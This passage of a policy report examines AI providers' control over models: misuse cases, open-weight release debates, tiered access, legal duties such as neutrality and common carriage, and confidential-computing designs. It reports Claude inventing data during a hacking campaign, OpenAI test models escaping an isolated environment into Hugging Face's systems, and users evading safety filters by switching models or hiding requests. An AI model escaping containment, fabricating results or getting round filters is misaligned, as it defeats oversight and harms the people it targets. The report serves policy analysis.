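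Anthropic's detection systems flagged the activity because it went on for so long. The company then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organizations and contacting the authorities. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests had failed, and monitoring and account bans worked only after a handful of the break-ins had succeeded. If the group had run its own copy of an open-weight model, the targets would have had to notice the intrusions themselves.

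The case is limited evidence. Anthropic is the main source and can see only what people do with Claude, so nobody knows how many similar campaigns it missed. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, which forced the operators to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski add that campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Better basic security would have stopped many such attacks, whichever model the attackers used.

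Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, but it could also have led to better vaccines. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, so the filter shifted some of the work to another model without stopping it.

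Filters worked better against a researcher who was planning bird flu experiments. They blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the weakest, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited help. Filters blocked almost none of the work of two scientists who were redesigning venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and the scientists' research could also produce painkillers. Anthropic banned both scientists for using Claude from unsupported regions, and it doesn't claim that any of the three meant harm.

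In the grant case, the platform had used zero data retention to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic concludes that detecting this kind of misuse will require retaining some data and checking who customers are. Honest laboratories would then lose some privacy too.

In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but this ended only the engineering help, because the service runs the platform on its own premises with a local model. The service gained more power over Mali's population without depending on an outside provider. When more organizations control their own AI, the people subject to one of them can therefore end up worse off.

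### Whether wide access helps defenders

The July open letter that Nvidia published acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It argues that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable strength. It also warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

An incident that same month gives them some support. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, but the models got out and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face fended them off partly by using open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The attacking models were closed, so keeping the weights secret did not protect against the developer's own mistake. But Hugging Face had signed the letter itself, and it employs unusually skilled people.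 A hospital with two IT staff might not have defended itself as well with the same models.

In a 27 July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei disputes the claim that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a virus from widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. This delay is a good reason to treat biology separately from software security. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given in clinics, whereas a software company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day.

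He worries that nobody can withdraw released weights, but he doesn't support banning American companies from using them, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He instead wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks. These tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to them because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

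Anthropic uses a version of the letter's argument for its own products. In its account of the espionage campaign, it defended releasing capable models by arguing that Claude's hacking abilities also make it crucial for defence. Both sides therefore want defenders to have strong models, but they disagree about whether defenders should hold the weights or depend on a provider that screens its customers.

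### What a release adds

One way to judge a release is by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what attackers could already do with existing models and tools. If a new open-weight model only offers what people can easily get elsewhere, publishing it adds little danger, even if its abilities sound alarming. Wallace and colleagues applied this test to gpt-oss.

Whether the release of Kimi K3 looks minor or serious depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further through the simulated network. It added no hacking ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it did give people a way to use such ability without filters, logs or the risk of a ban.

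Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the test also allows small increases in risk to accumulate. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises attackers' success rate by no more than two percentage points over the best model already available. Five releases in a row could each pass and together raise the rate from 10% to 20%, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Nobody can take the earlier releases back. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the whole trend.

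### Why test scores can't settle the choice

Even a perfect hacking test would supply only part of the estimate needed:

extra harm = number of attempts × rise in success rate × damage per success

The simulated network gives a rough estimate of the success rate of attacks on a company with poor defences, but it doesn't measure how many people will try or what they will destroy. If the success rate rises from zero to one in ten, ten attempts a year would lead to one more break-in, and 10,000 attempts would lead to 1,000 more.

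None of these terms covers the harm from concentrated power. Estimating that harm requires judging how likely a provider or government is to abuse its control, how many users the abuse would affect, how badly, and for how long. Capability tests help only by showing how much people would lose if they had to use a weaker model. A high score can support both sides of the argument, because the capabilities that make Kimi K3.1 Pro more dangerous in the hands of criminals also make it a better fallback for a security team that loses access to Claude.

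People can therefore accept every number from AISI and still disagree about provider control. Someone who thinks an engineered pandemic is the worst realistic outcome may tolerate a good deal of dependence on providers to make one less likely, while someone who expects governments to misuse control over AI may tolerate more cyberattacks to limit that control.

### Designs between hosted access and open weights

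Several designs try to keep some protection without leaving every model permanently under its provider's control.

| Design | Who decides | Misuse it can prevent | Power it leaves concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The developer, sometimes with a government | Use of the strongest models by people who fail the vetting | The developer chooses the users and keeps all four levers |
| Delayed release of weights | The developer | Attacks on flaws that defenders fix during the delay | Early access, until the weights come out |
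| Capability thresholds | The developer, or a regulator | Release of models above a set level of danger | Whoever sets and measures the threshold decides which models stay closed |
| Tiered access | Developers, regulators or an independent body | Anonymous use of the most capable systems | Providers keep the top tier, and whoever assigns the tiers controls entry |

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an example of vetted access. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model as good at hacking. Anthropic now argues that vetting is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because a filter can't determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question. But a careful attacker can steal an approved user's credentials, and an honest researcher without a well-known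 employer may never get approval. The government's list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 in June shows that a state can take over the choice of who gets access.

Delaying the release of a model's weights preserves provider control only until the release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find software flaws. An AI governance researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require registration for their most hacking-capable models with no end date,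 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Two weeks is a short delay. With the announcement, Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. If none had been fixed by then, volunteers and companies would have had to repair about 174 a day to finish before the weights came out. A longer delay would protect more people, but it would also prolong Z.ai's sole control over who could use the model.

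Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the safety organization Concordia AI, propose using capability thresholds to decide whether and how to release a model. The thresholds divide models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of a green model, limit or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. An open-weight model would reach a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add protections later. Developers would also judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could modify it to do.

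The framework leaves these judgements mainly to developers, including Z.ai, whose handling of GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. If the threshold for permitted hacking ability stayed fixed while models improved, a growing share of the best models would be available only through providers.

Tse and colleagues suggest another protection that gives the provider no continuing control over the model. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. They cite studies in which such models resisted later tampering far better than models given safeguards after training, with no loss on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model the missing information, and the developer decides what every copy will not know. Filtering also seems better suited to virology than to hacking, since much of what helps a model attack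 software also helps it write and repair software.

Toh and Jain propose the most comprehensive scheme. Systems for learning would have open weights and allow anonymous use. Systems for research and development would require more identification from users as the systems became more capable, and some could still be downloadable. The most capable systems would have no public weights, and only vetted organizations could use them. A system's tier would depend on its capability, its autonomy, its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these criteria pointed to different tiers, the strictest would apply, so a company couldn't put a powerful hacking agent in the open tier by calling it a teaching tool.

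They want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to set the tiers, because developers who classify their own models face no outside check and legislation is slow. This would take the decision away from companies with a commercial interest in it. But a hospital that wanted one of the most capable models could no longer keep its own copy as a fallback. It would need approval to use the model, and the provider would keep all four levers.

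## Legal analyses of duties for AI providers

A hospital that gets approval to use a closed model still depends on the company that runs it. The law could reduce this dependence by limiting how providers use the four levers, even if the weights stay with the provider. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces this idea to English courts that, by the fourteenth century, required innkeepers to treat similar customers alike. Lawmakers later imposed comparable duties on railways, banks and telephone companies.

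### Five kinds of duty

A *common carrier*, such as a railway, must serve anyone who pays, on equal terms. *Public-utility regulation* also controls the price and keeps the service running, as it does for electricity. *Structural separation* bars a company from competing with the customers who depend on it. A *public option* is a government service, such as a public library, that people can use instead of a private one. *Due process* means that people affected by a decision get notice, reasons and an appeal.

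| Duty | What it would require | Lever it limits most |
|---|---|---|
| Common carriage | Serve every lawful customer on equal terms | Revoking access |
| Public-utility regulation | Charge a fair price and keep the service going | Setting the terms; retiring models |
| Structural separation | Stay out of customers' lines of business | None directly, but it removes a motive for misuse |
| Public option | Nothing from private providers | None directly, but users get somewhere else to go |
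| Due process | Explain a suspension and hear an appeal | Revoking access |

These duties do little to limit monitoring, which is mainly a matter for privacy law. Common carriage bans discrimination but not poor treatment that applies to everyone, so a provider could still replace a model overnight for all its customers. Under structural separation, a provider that sells no coding tool has no competitive reason to restrict model access for companies that do, but it could still close their accounts over politics or on a government's orders.

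### Sitaraman and Narechania's antimonopoly proposal

In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania (2023) propose combining several of these duties. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In 2023, Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI chips, and three companies dominated cloud computing. A company that controls one layer can favour its own business in the next, for example by charging rival apps more for a model than it charges its own. Sitaraman and Narechania want rules that prevent such conduct, which antitrust lawsuits address case by case and only after the damage is done.

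Their main suggestion for structural separation is to split cloud computing from the layers above it. Google, which rents out computing power and sells Gemini, would have to give up one of those businesses, while OpenAI could keep ChatGPT. Separating models from applications would be more drastic, because OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT and Anthropic would have to give up Claude Code. Any separation rule is attractive because a regulator only has to check which businesses a company is in, rather than monitor how it treats each customer.

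Companies that stayed in several layers would have to offer equal access. Cloud providers would serve any customer at public, uniform prices, and similar rules could cover models sold through an API. The price rules are essential because a provider can get rid of a customer by charging too much, as Reddit's quote to Apollo's developer showed. In some industries, regulators set the price and allow the company a reasonable return. That would be difficult for AI because costs fall so fast that an approved price could be out of date within months.

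Other rules would make it easier for users to switch AI providers, much as telephone companies had to let departing customers keep their numbers. For models, Sitaraman and Narechania suggest *federated learning*, in which companies train a shared model while each keeps its own data. No single developer would then get all the benefit of what its users teach the model.

Their public option would provide computing power and data so that startups and universities could build models without relying on the big companies. They warn that a government that merely bought capacity from the big companies would strengthen those companies. They also suggest licensing some models to ensure safety and prevent wasteful investment. This suggestion fits poorly with the rest of their proposal, because a licensing requirement keeps newcomers out and a government can withhold licences.

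The case for treating AI as a utility has weakened since 2023. Narechania argued that machine learning is a *natural monopoly*, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. But Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how DeepSeek met or exceeded the performance of American companies with a fraction of their resources, and many rival companies host its models. The case for equal access doesn't depend on a natural monopoly, because a firm that would take months to move its software to another supplier is vulnerable to its current one even if there are several others.

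### Neutrality proposals and bills

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a rule that applies only to models. They cite figures from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that put Anthropic at 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. Although the market leader changes, they argue that a company that leads for only a few months after each major release can still do lasting damage to the businesses that depend on it. They call this pattern "serial monopoly".

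Their sample bill would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability and the versions of a model they can use. A provider could still sell faster service at a higher price. But it couldn't favour apps it owns or has invested in when chips are scarce, charge customers for switching to another model, or use customers' confidential business information to compete with them.

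Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. Anthropic said it was short of computing power, but under the rule it would have had to ration Claude without favouring its own coding tool. The rule mentions the availability of versions, so it would probably also have covered OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor its newest models. OpenAI could have replied that a customer is not similarly situated if its new owner has admitted to breaking the rules on distillation. A court would then have had to decide whether that was OpenAI's real reason or a pretext.

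In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) repeated the case in May and urged Congress or state legislatures to act. Congress has considered related bills, but they would do less for a customer who has lost access to a model.

| Proposal | Legal status | Lever it would limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sitaraman and Narechania's, 2023 | Academic proposal | Revoking access and setting prices |
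| American Innovation and Choice Online Act, 2022 | Never passed | Revoking access or setting terms to favour the company's own products |
| Ramzanali and Rajan's, January 2026 | Sample text, not a bill before Congress | Revoking access, setting prices and withholding new versions |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, 2026 | House bill | None directly, since it concerns disclosure |

The 2022 bill would have applied only to platforms that the government designated, which would probably have included some AI models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the transparency bill would cover companies that meet certain thresholds and offer general-purpose models with at least a billion weights.

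The closest precedent for the neutrality proposal is *net neutrality*, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow lawful traffic. The Federal Communications Commission restored this rule in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. California's own version had survived a court challenge. Legal analysis can establish that the terms of a neutrality rule would have protected Windsurf, but not that the rule would have survived in court or that an agency would have enforced it in time to help.

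### European rules on reasons, appeals and switching

Under the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, an online marketplace that suspends a seller must give reasons, and it must normally give 30 days' notice before ending the service altogether. Göhsl (2026) explains in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the regulation covers only services that connect businesses with consumers and have contracts with both. A developer that buys access to a model and sells its own software doesn't use the provider to reach consumers, but one that offers an app inside ChatGPT might be covered, because OpenAI has contracts with both the developer and the person using the app.

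The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would repeal the regulation, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Commission considers much of the regulation redundant. National governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could start, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the repeal had not taken effect.

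The Digital Services Act is also in force and requires services that host users' content to explain why they closed an account for breaking the rules. Larger platforms must also hear appeals and let users take a dispute to an outside body. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI will have to assess risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data from January 2027. The rules on reasons and appeals apply to hosts and platforms, so the designation doesn't by itself entitle a suspended ChatGPT user to an explanation or an appeal. It also concerns ChatGPT's search function, so a business that uses the API is even further from its scope.

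A third law, the Digital Markets Act, restricts how very large "gatekeepers" treat the businesses that depend on them. It has no category for generative AI, and the Commission decided in its 2026 review not to add one, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The European Commission's *DMA Review* leaves open whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already in the law. The Act also borrows definitions from the regulation that the Omnibus would repeal. Lawmakers will have to rewrite those definitions, and Göhsl suggests that they could include AI agents when they do.

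The Data Act comes closest to covering a model API. Since September 2025 it has given cloud customers rights to switch providers. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a business paying for a model by the token is in substance buying computing power, so the switching rules probably apply. Someone chatting with an assistant probably has no such rights, because they are buying answers, much as a music subscriber buys music. The music example comes from Commission guidance, which doesn't bind the courts.

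From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching. But Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that lawmakers have not settled which services the law covers or whether a customer can leave a fixed-term contract early. The governments' version of the Omnibus would expressly let providers charge proportionate penalties for early termination.

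### American disputes over common carriers

Ohio's attorney general sued in 2021 to have Google Search declared a common carrier. The state argued that information is a good that can be transported (Perlman, *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case*, 2025). An appeals court disagreed on 8 June 2026, holding that Google doesn't transport property or serve its users "indifferently" (Koenig, *Ohio Appeals Court Agrees*, 2026). It also considered common-carrier law poorly suited to regulating the editorial output of a free service (MLex, *Google not a common carrier, Ohio appeals court affirms*, 2026).

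The point about free services wouldn't apply to a model API, because customers pay for it. The rest of the reasoning would probably favour the provider. A model composes its answers, which makes it even less like a parcel service than a search engine is. Providers also screen their customers and reserve some models for vetted ones, so they don't serve people indifferently. But the case concerned old judge-made law. According to Eric Goldman's blog post *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026), the court noted that the legislature hadn't addressed the question. A legislature could still try to create the duty by statute.

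In 2021, Texas passed a statute restricting the largest social media platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld it and agreed with the state that the platforms are common carriers, according to Inside Privacy's *Fifth Circuit Upholds Texas Law Restricting Online Censorship*. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling on 1 July 2024. The majority thought Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying the law to curated feeds such as Facebook's, according to AEI's *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough*. Late that year, the case went back to a trial court, which was to determine which activities the law covers. The vacated decision is no longer a precedent for common-carrier duties, and the statute concerns sites where people post to one another, not AI models.

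### A small firm loses its account

Suppose a four-person firm in Belgium sells a program that checks rental contracts. The program runs on a closed model, which the firm pays for by the token. Then the provider suspends the firm's account without giving a reason.

Under today's contract, the firm can appeal to the provider's own staff. It could also sue, but if the contract allows immediate suspension, it would probably lose, as Parler did when it asked a judge to restore its hosting. Even a strong case might cost more than the firm can afford.

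European law probably wouldn't require the provider to explain why it closed the firm's account. The rules for online marketplaces don't apply because the provider has no contract with the firm's customers. The firm also isn't using the API to host content for others. The Data Act could help the firm switch providers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the notice period for switching can't exceed two months, the move should normally take no more than 30 days, and the firm then has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. The firm could take the contracts it had uploaded and the examples it had used for fine-tuning, but not the fine-tuned weights, because the Act gives no access to a model's weights. The switching rules also wouldn't require the provider to reopen the account.

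Under Ramzanali and Rajan's rule, the firm would have to show that the provider treated it worse than similar customers. The provider would have to publish its policies on denying service but not explain individual decisions, so the firm might never learn whether the provider suspected fraud, disliked the firm's owners or had made a mistake. The sample text also leaves open who could enforce the rule, so the firm might have to persuade an agency to take up its case.

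A strict common-carrier duty would be more useful to the firm, which would need to show only that it was willing to pay and that the provider refused to serve it. The provider would then have to prove that it had a lawful ground for refusing.

| Legal basis | Must the provider give a reason? | Can the firm regain access? | Can it retrieve its data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's contract | Probably not | If the provider agrees | Depends on the contract |
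| EU rules now in force | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Ramzanali and Rajan's rule | No, only publish its policies | If the firm proves unjust discrimination | Not covered |
| Strict common-carrier duty | Yes, once the firm sues | Yes, unless the provider has a lawful ground | Not covered |

A right to reasons would place little burden on the provider here and make the other rights much easier to use. Speed matters too, because a four-person firm might not survive several weeks without its only product.

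### Misuse, speech and new concentrations of power

A duty to serve everyone could prevent a provider from shutting out criminals. Ramzanali and Rajan therefore want exceptions for crime, fraud and security risks, but their sample text has a drafting error, under which nothing in the rule shall require a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses providers from guarding against fraud, when the purpose was to let them refuse fraudsters. A court could still allow those refusals, since a fraudster isn't similarly situated to an honest customer.

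The harder problem is how broad to make the exceptions. Narrow ones might force a provider that suspects a scientist of dangerous work to prove it with evidence it would rather keep secret, while broad ones would let a provider cite security whenever it wants to drop a rival. One exception covers firms controlled by a foreign adversary, using a definition from a 2024 law under which a 20% stake is enough. It would let Anthropic keep refusing the Singapore software firm with a majority owner in Shanghai, even if the firm's work is harmless.

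American providers would also argue that the Constitution protects their choices as speech. The Ohio court thought common-carrier duties would raise this problem for Google's search results, according to *Google wins an Ohio appeals ruling* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. AI developers have at least as good a claim to editorial control, because they train their models to prefer some answers to others. But a rule about whom a provider serves can leave those answers alone. Anthropic could have charged Windsurf the same price as everyone else without changing Claude's answers. This reply to the speech argument is convincing for rules on access and price, but much less so for rules on how a model must answer.

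Regulation can also entrench large companies, which can afford more lawyers. Ramzanali and Rajan's text sets no minimum company size, so a startup that hosts one open-weight model would have the same duties as OpenAI. Congress could fix this with a threshold like those in the transparency bill. Stanford's Mark Lemley warned of "locking in an oligopoly" when he criticised a different proposal, which might exempt existing models from new limits on training data (quoted in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability*, 2026). The same objection applies to the licensing that Sitaraman and Narechania suggest. It is weaker against neutrality rules, which mostly burden companies with their own apps to favour.

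The regulator could become a point of control, because an agency that decides what counts as unreasonable for every provider has influence over all their users. The exceptions add to this power, because a provider could refuse anyone on a federal list of national security risks. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how an American company might end up on such a list. A strict duty to serve can also strengthen the government's position as a customer. If the law had required Anthropic to permit every lawful use, the company would have had to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

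Congress could reduce the danger of abuse by letting state attorneys general and private parties enforce the rule, an option Ramzanali and Rajan mention. No single official would then decide every case. Structural separation leaves a regulator less discretion than equal-access rules do. A duty to give reasons would be even harder to abuse, because an agency that can only make a provider explain its decision cannot choose whom the provider serves.

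## Technical trials of limits on provider power

Legal duties restrain a provider only if somebody enforces them. Engineers have also tried to build hosted AI in which the provider can't read requests or secretly swap the model. Some of these systems already serve ordinary phone users. Tools that protect users from being cut off are simpler, and most don't use cryptography.

### Sealing a provider out of its own machines

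The tenant who pasted a rental contract into a chatbot had to trust the provider not to read it, because the provider's machines decrypt the text. *Confidential computing* moves the decryption into a sealed area of the chips, which encrypts its memory with keys the machine's owner doesn't have.

1. When the server starts, the chip computes a *digest* of the software it loads. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
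2. The chip signs the digest with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. The signed statement is an *attestation*.
3. The tenant's phone checks the signature and compares the digest with a list of approved versions.
4. If both are right, the phone encrypts the contract so that only the sealed area can decrypt it.
5. The model processes the contract there and returns an encrypted reply, and the software deletes the text.

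Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. MacRumors (2026) reported that on 8 June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new machines combine Nvidia and Intel chips with a Google security chip. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of this hardware. For parts that could leak data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so corrupting one vendor is not enough to defeat it.

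Apple devices won't connect to servers running software that Apple hasn't approved, and Apple promises to publish all the software it approves. Apple could still approve a version that copied people's requests, but outside researchers would have a chance to find the copying code. The extension was still a preview in July, and Apple's own servers kept running alongside it, according to InfoQ (2026).

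Google's version runs Gemini models on chips that Google designs. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a public ledger to which Google adds a digest of each server program before the program handles any traffic. In that first release, outsiders could not yet inspect the attestations.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the design, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on it. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google "as a whole organization". Google's central scheduling system certifies every server, so the company could still monitor users by making it certify a server that sends copies of their data elsewhere. A government able to compel Google could presumably use the same method.

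### The cost in speed

Encryption slows a model down, but the size of the slowdown differed across three tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports throughput losses of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on the same type of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the newer B200, part of the Blackwell family that, according to Nvidia, Apple's system uses at Google.

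| Test | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid, four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate by dividing the drop in speed by the slower speed. The smaller model fell from 1,459 tokens a second to 1,239, a drop of 15% from the original speed. They advise operators to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity.

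Software explains much of the variation. Every command the main processor sends to an AI chip has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a stripped-down test by Asad and Grunseid, a step with 181 separate commands took 2.4 times as long in sealed mode. Bundling the commands into one cut the slowdown to 4%. Standard software that doesn't bundle commands can lose 30% to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, and they measured only speed, not whether sealed mode is secure.

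### Attacks on the seal

In 2025, researchers broke the seal with two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time. An eavesdropper can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. With TEE.fail, the researchers obtained keys used for attestation, which could let an unsealed machine pass as a sealed one. SC Media reported that Intel and AMD did not plan to fix the flaw.

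*TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist these attacks better because the attacker has to install the device by hand. This helps against outside intruders, but a user worried about the provider can't rely on guards who work for it. Apple's arrangement is somewhat better because Google guards the building while Apple approves the software.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software, without physical access, to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Attestation depends on such secrets, so users have to trust the chip maker's engineering as well as its honesty.

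### Paying without giving a name

A provider that can't read a request may still know who sent it. Google uses anonymous tokens to keep the sender's identity separate from the request. One server checks the user's device and issues a token, which the device presents to the AI system instead of a name. Relays run by other companies hide the device's internet address. Apple's system also uses anonymous authentication and relays, according to Converge Digest.

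A paid API is harder to make anonymous because the provider has to know that each request is covered. Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, propose that users put a deposit into a public contract on a blockchain. Each request then uses a numbered ticket and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here it shows that the sender is one of the depositors, and that the sender's money covers the ticket:

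(ticket number + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds

Someone who deposits $10 for requests costing at most 50 cents each can send 20 requests. If each request actually costs 10 cents, the provider refunds 40 cents each time. After 20 requests the refunds total $8, which raises the overall limit to 36 requests.

To stop people from using a ticket twice, the design hides each user's secret key, k, in a straight line, y = k + ax, where the ticket determines the slope a and the message determines x. One request gives the provider one point on the line, which is not enough to find k. A second message with the same ticket gives the provider another point. From the points (2, 13) and (5, 22), for instance, it can calculate a slope of 3 and a key of 7. Anyone who has the key can take the deposit.

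The proposal has been partly demonstrated. The demonstration leaves out the penalty for reusing tickets because including it would slow the proofs down. In a reply to the proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer warned that the length and timing of answers could still link a user's requests. Selling answers in a few fixed sizes would hide most of this information, at an estimated extra cost of 20% to 40%.

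The text of a conversation can also reveal who wrote it. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to its existing customers. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content, then looked for the most similar conversation with a known author. This method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of coding users and up to about 10% of general chatbot users. With the same settings, it also wrongly identified 10% of people who weren't in the provider's records as existing customers.

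Removing names and rewriting the prompts made almost no difference. The coding result comes from only about 30 known users, but a high rate is plausible because programmers often return to the same project. An anonymous token probably protects someone better if they ask about many unrelated subjects.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a provider process a request without decrypting it, so users don't have to trust a chip maker. *Multi-party computation* instead splits the data between companies. To multiply the private number 12 by 3, a user could give one company 5 and another 7. The companies would return 15 and 21, which the user would add to get 36, and neither company would see the 12. In a real system, the user would choose the split at random and would have to trust the companies not to combine their shares.

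A language model needs billions of such multiplications, along with other operations that are much harder to split. Anderson and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that these methods could handle simple tasks such as creating a digital signature, but a modern AI task takes millions to billions of times more computation. They considered both methods infeasible for AI in practice, which is why Apple and Google rely on sealed hardware.

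### Proving which model replied

Attestation can also limit secret changes to a model. A provider could publish a digest of the model's weights, and the chip could confirm that it had loaded weights with that digest. *PAL*M* (2026) develops a system of this kind, in which Intel and Nvidia hardware signs statements about a model's properties. The system assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not cover physical attacks. Apple and Google publish records of their server software, but neither company promises in its description to do the same for weights.

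A provider can change a model's answers without changing its weights, by editing the system prompt or the router, so these need a record too. A digest of the weights alone would not have revealed the altered instructions given to Grok in 2025.

Tests based only on a model's replies can miss cheating by providers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to distinguish full-precision models from compressed copies, but it did no better than chance.

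A cryptographic proof could show which weights produced a reply without depending on a chip maker. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a digest that ties the provider to specific weights without revealing them. After each reply, it computes a zero-knowledge proof that running those weights on the user's prompt gives that reply, and the user's software checks the proof. But Cai and colleagues write that these proofs carry a substantial overhead for large models, and they consider sealed hardware more promising.

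A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is good, or even that it is the advertised one. To show that, an auditor would have to test the model and sign the same digest. The provider can also openly publish a new digest and retire the old model at any time, and although proofs can expose the change, they can't give users a right to refuse it.

### Detecting misuse without reading requests

A provider that can't read conversations can't warn the police about a planned shooting. Google responds to this problem by putting its safety filters inside the sealed area, where they check each reply without any person seeing it. The provider can still refuse requests but loses most of its ability to investigate. Deleting each request also removes the kind of history that exposed the 2025 spying campaign.

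Google can also collect statistics from sealed servers, with enough random noise added to hide individuals. It might learn that questions about hacking have increased without learning who asked them.

Crapis and Buterin propose that users put down a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. Each penalty goes on a public record, so outsiders can check whether the provider imposes suspiciously many. However, the provider doesn't have to give evidence, and a wrongly accused user might have to give up anonymity to protest. A $500 deposit would also do little to deter a state intelligence service, though it would deter a prankster.

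These designs are therefore better suited to everyday assistants than to the models most useful for hacking or biology, whose users Anthropic already wants to identify. A provider could offer sealed, anonymous access to its ordinary models and vet only the people who use the dangerous ones. Users of the ordinary models would then not lose privacy because of what others might do with the dangerous ones.

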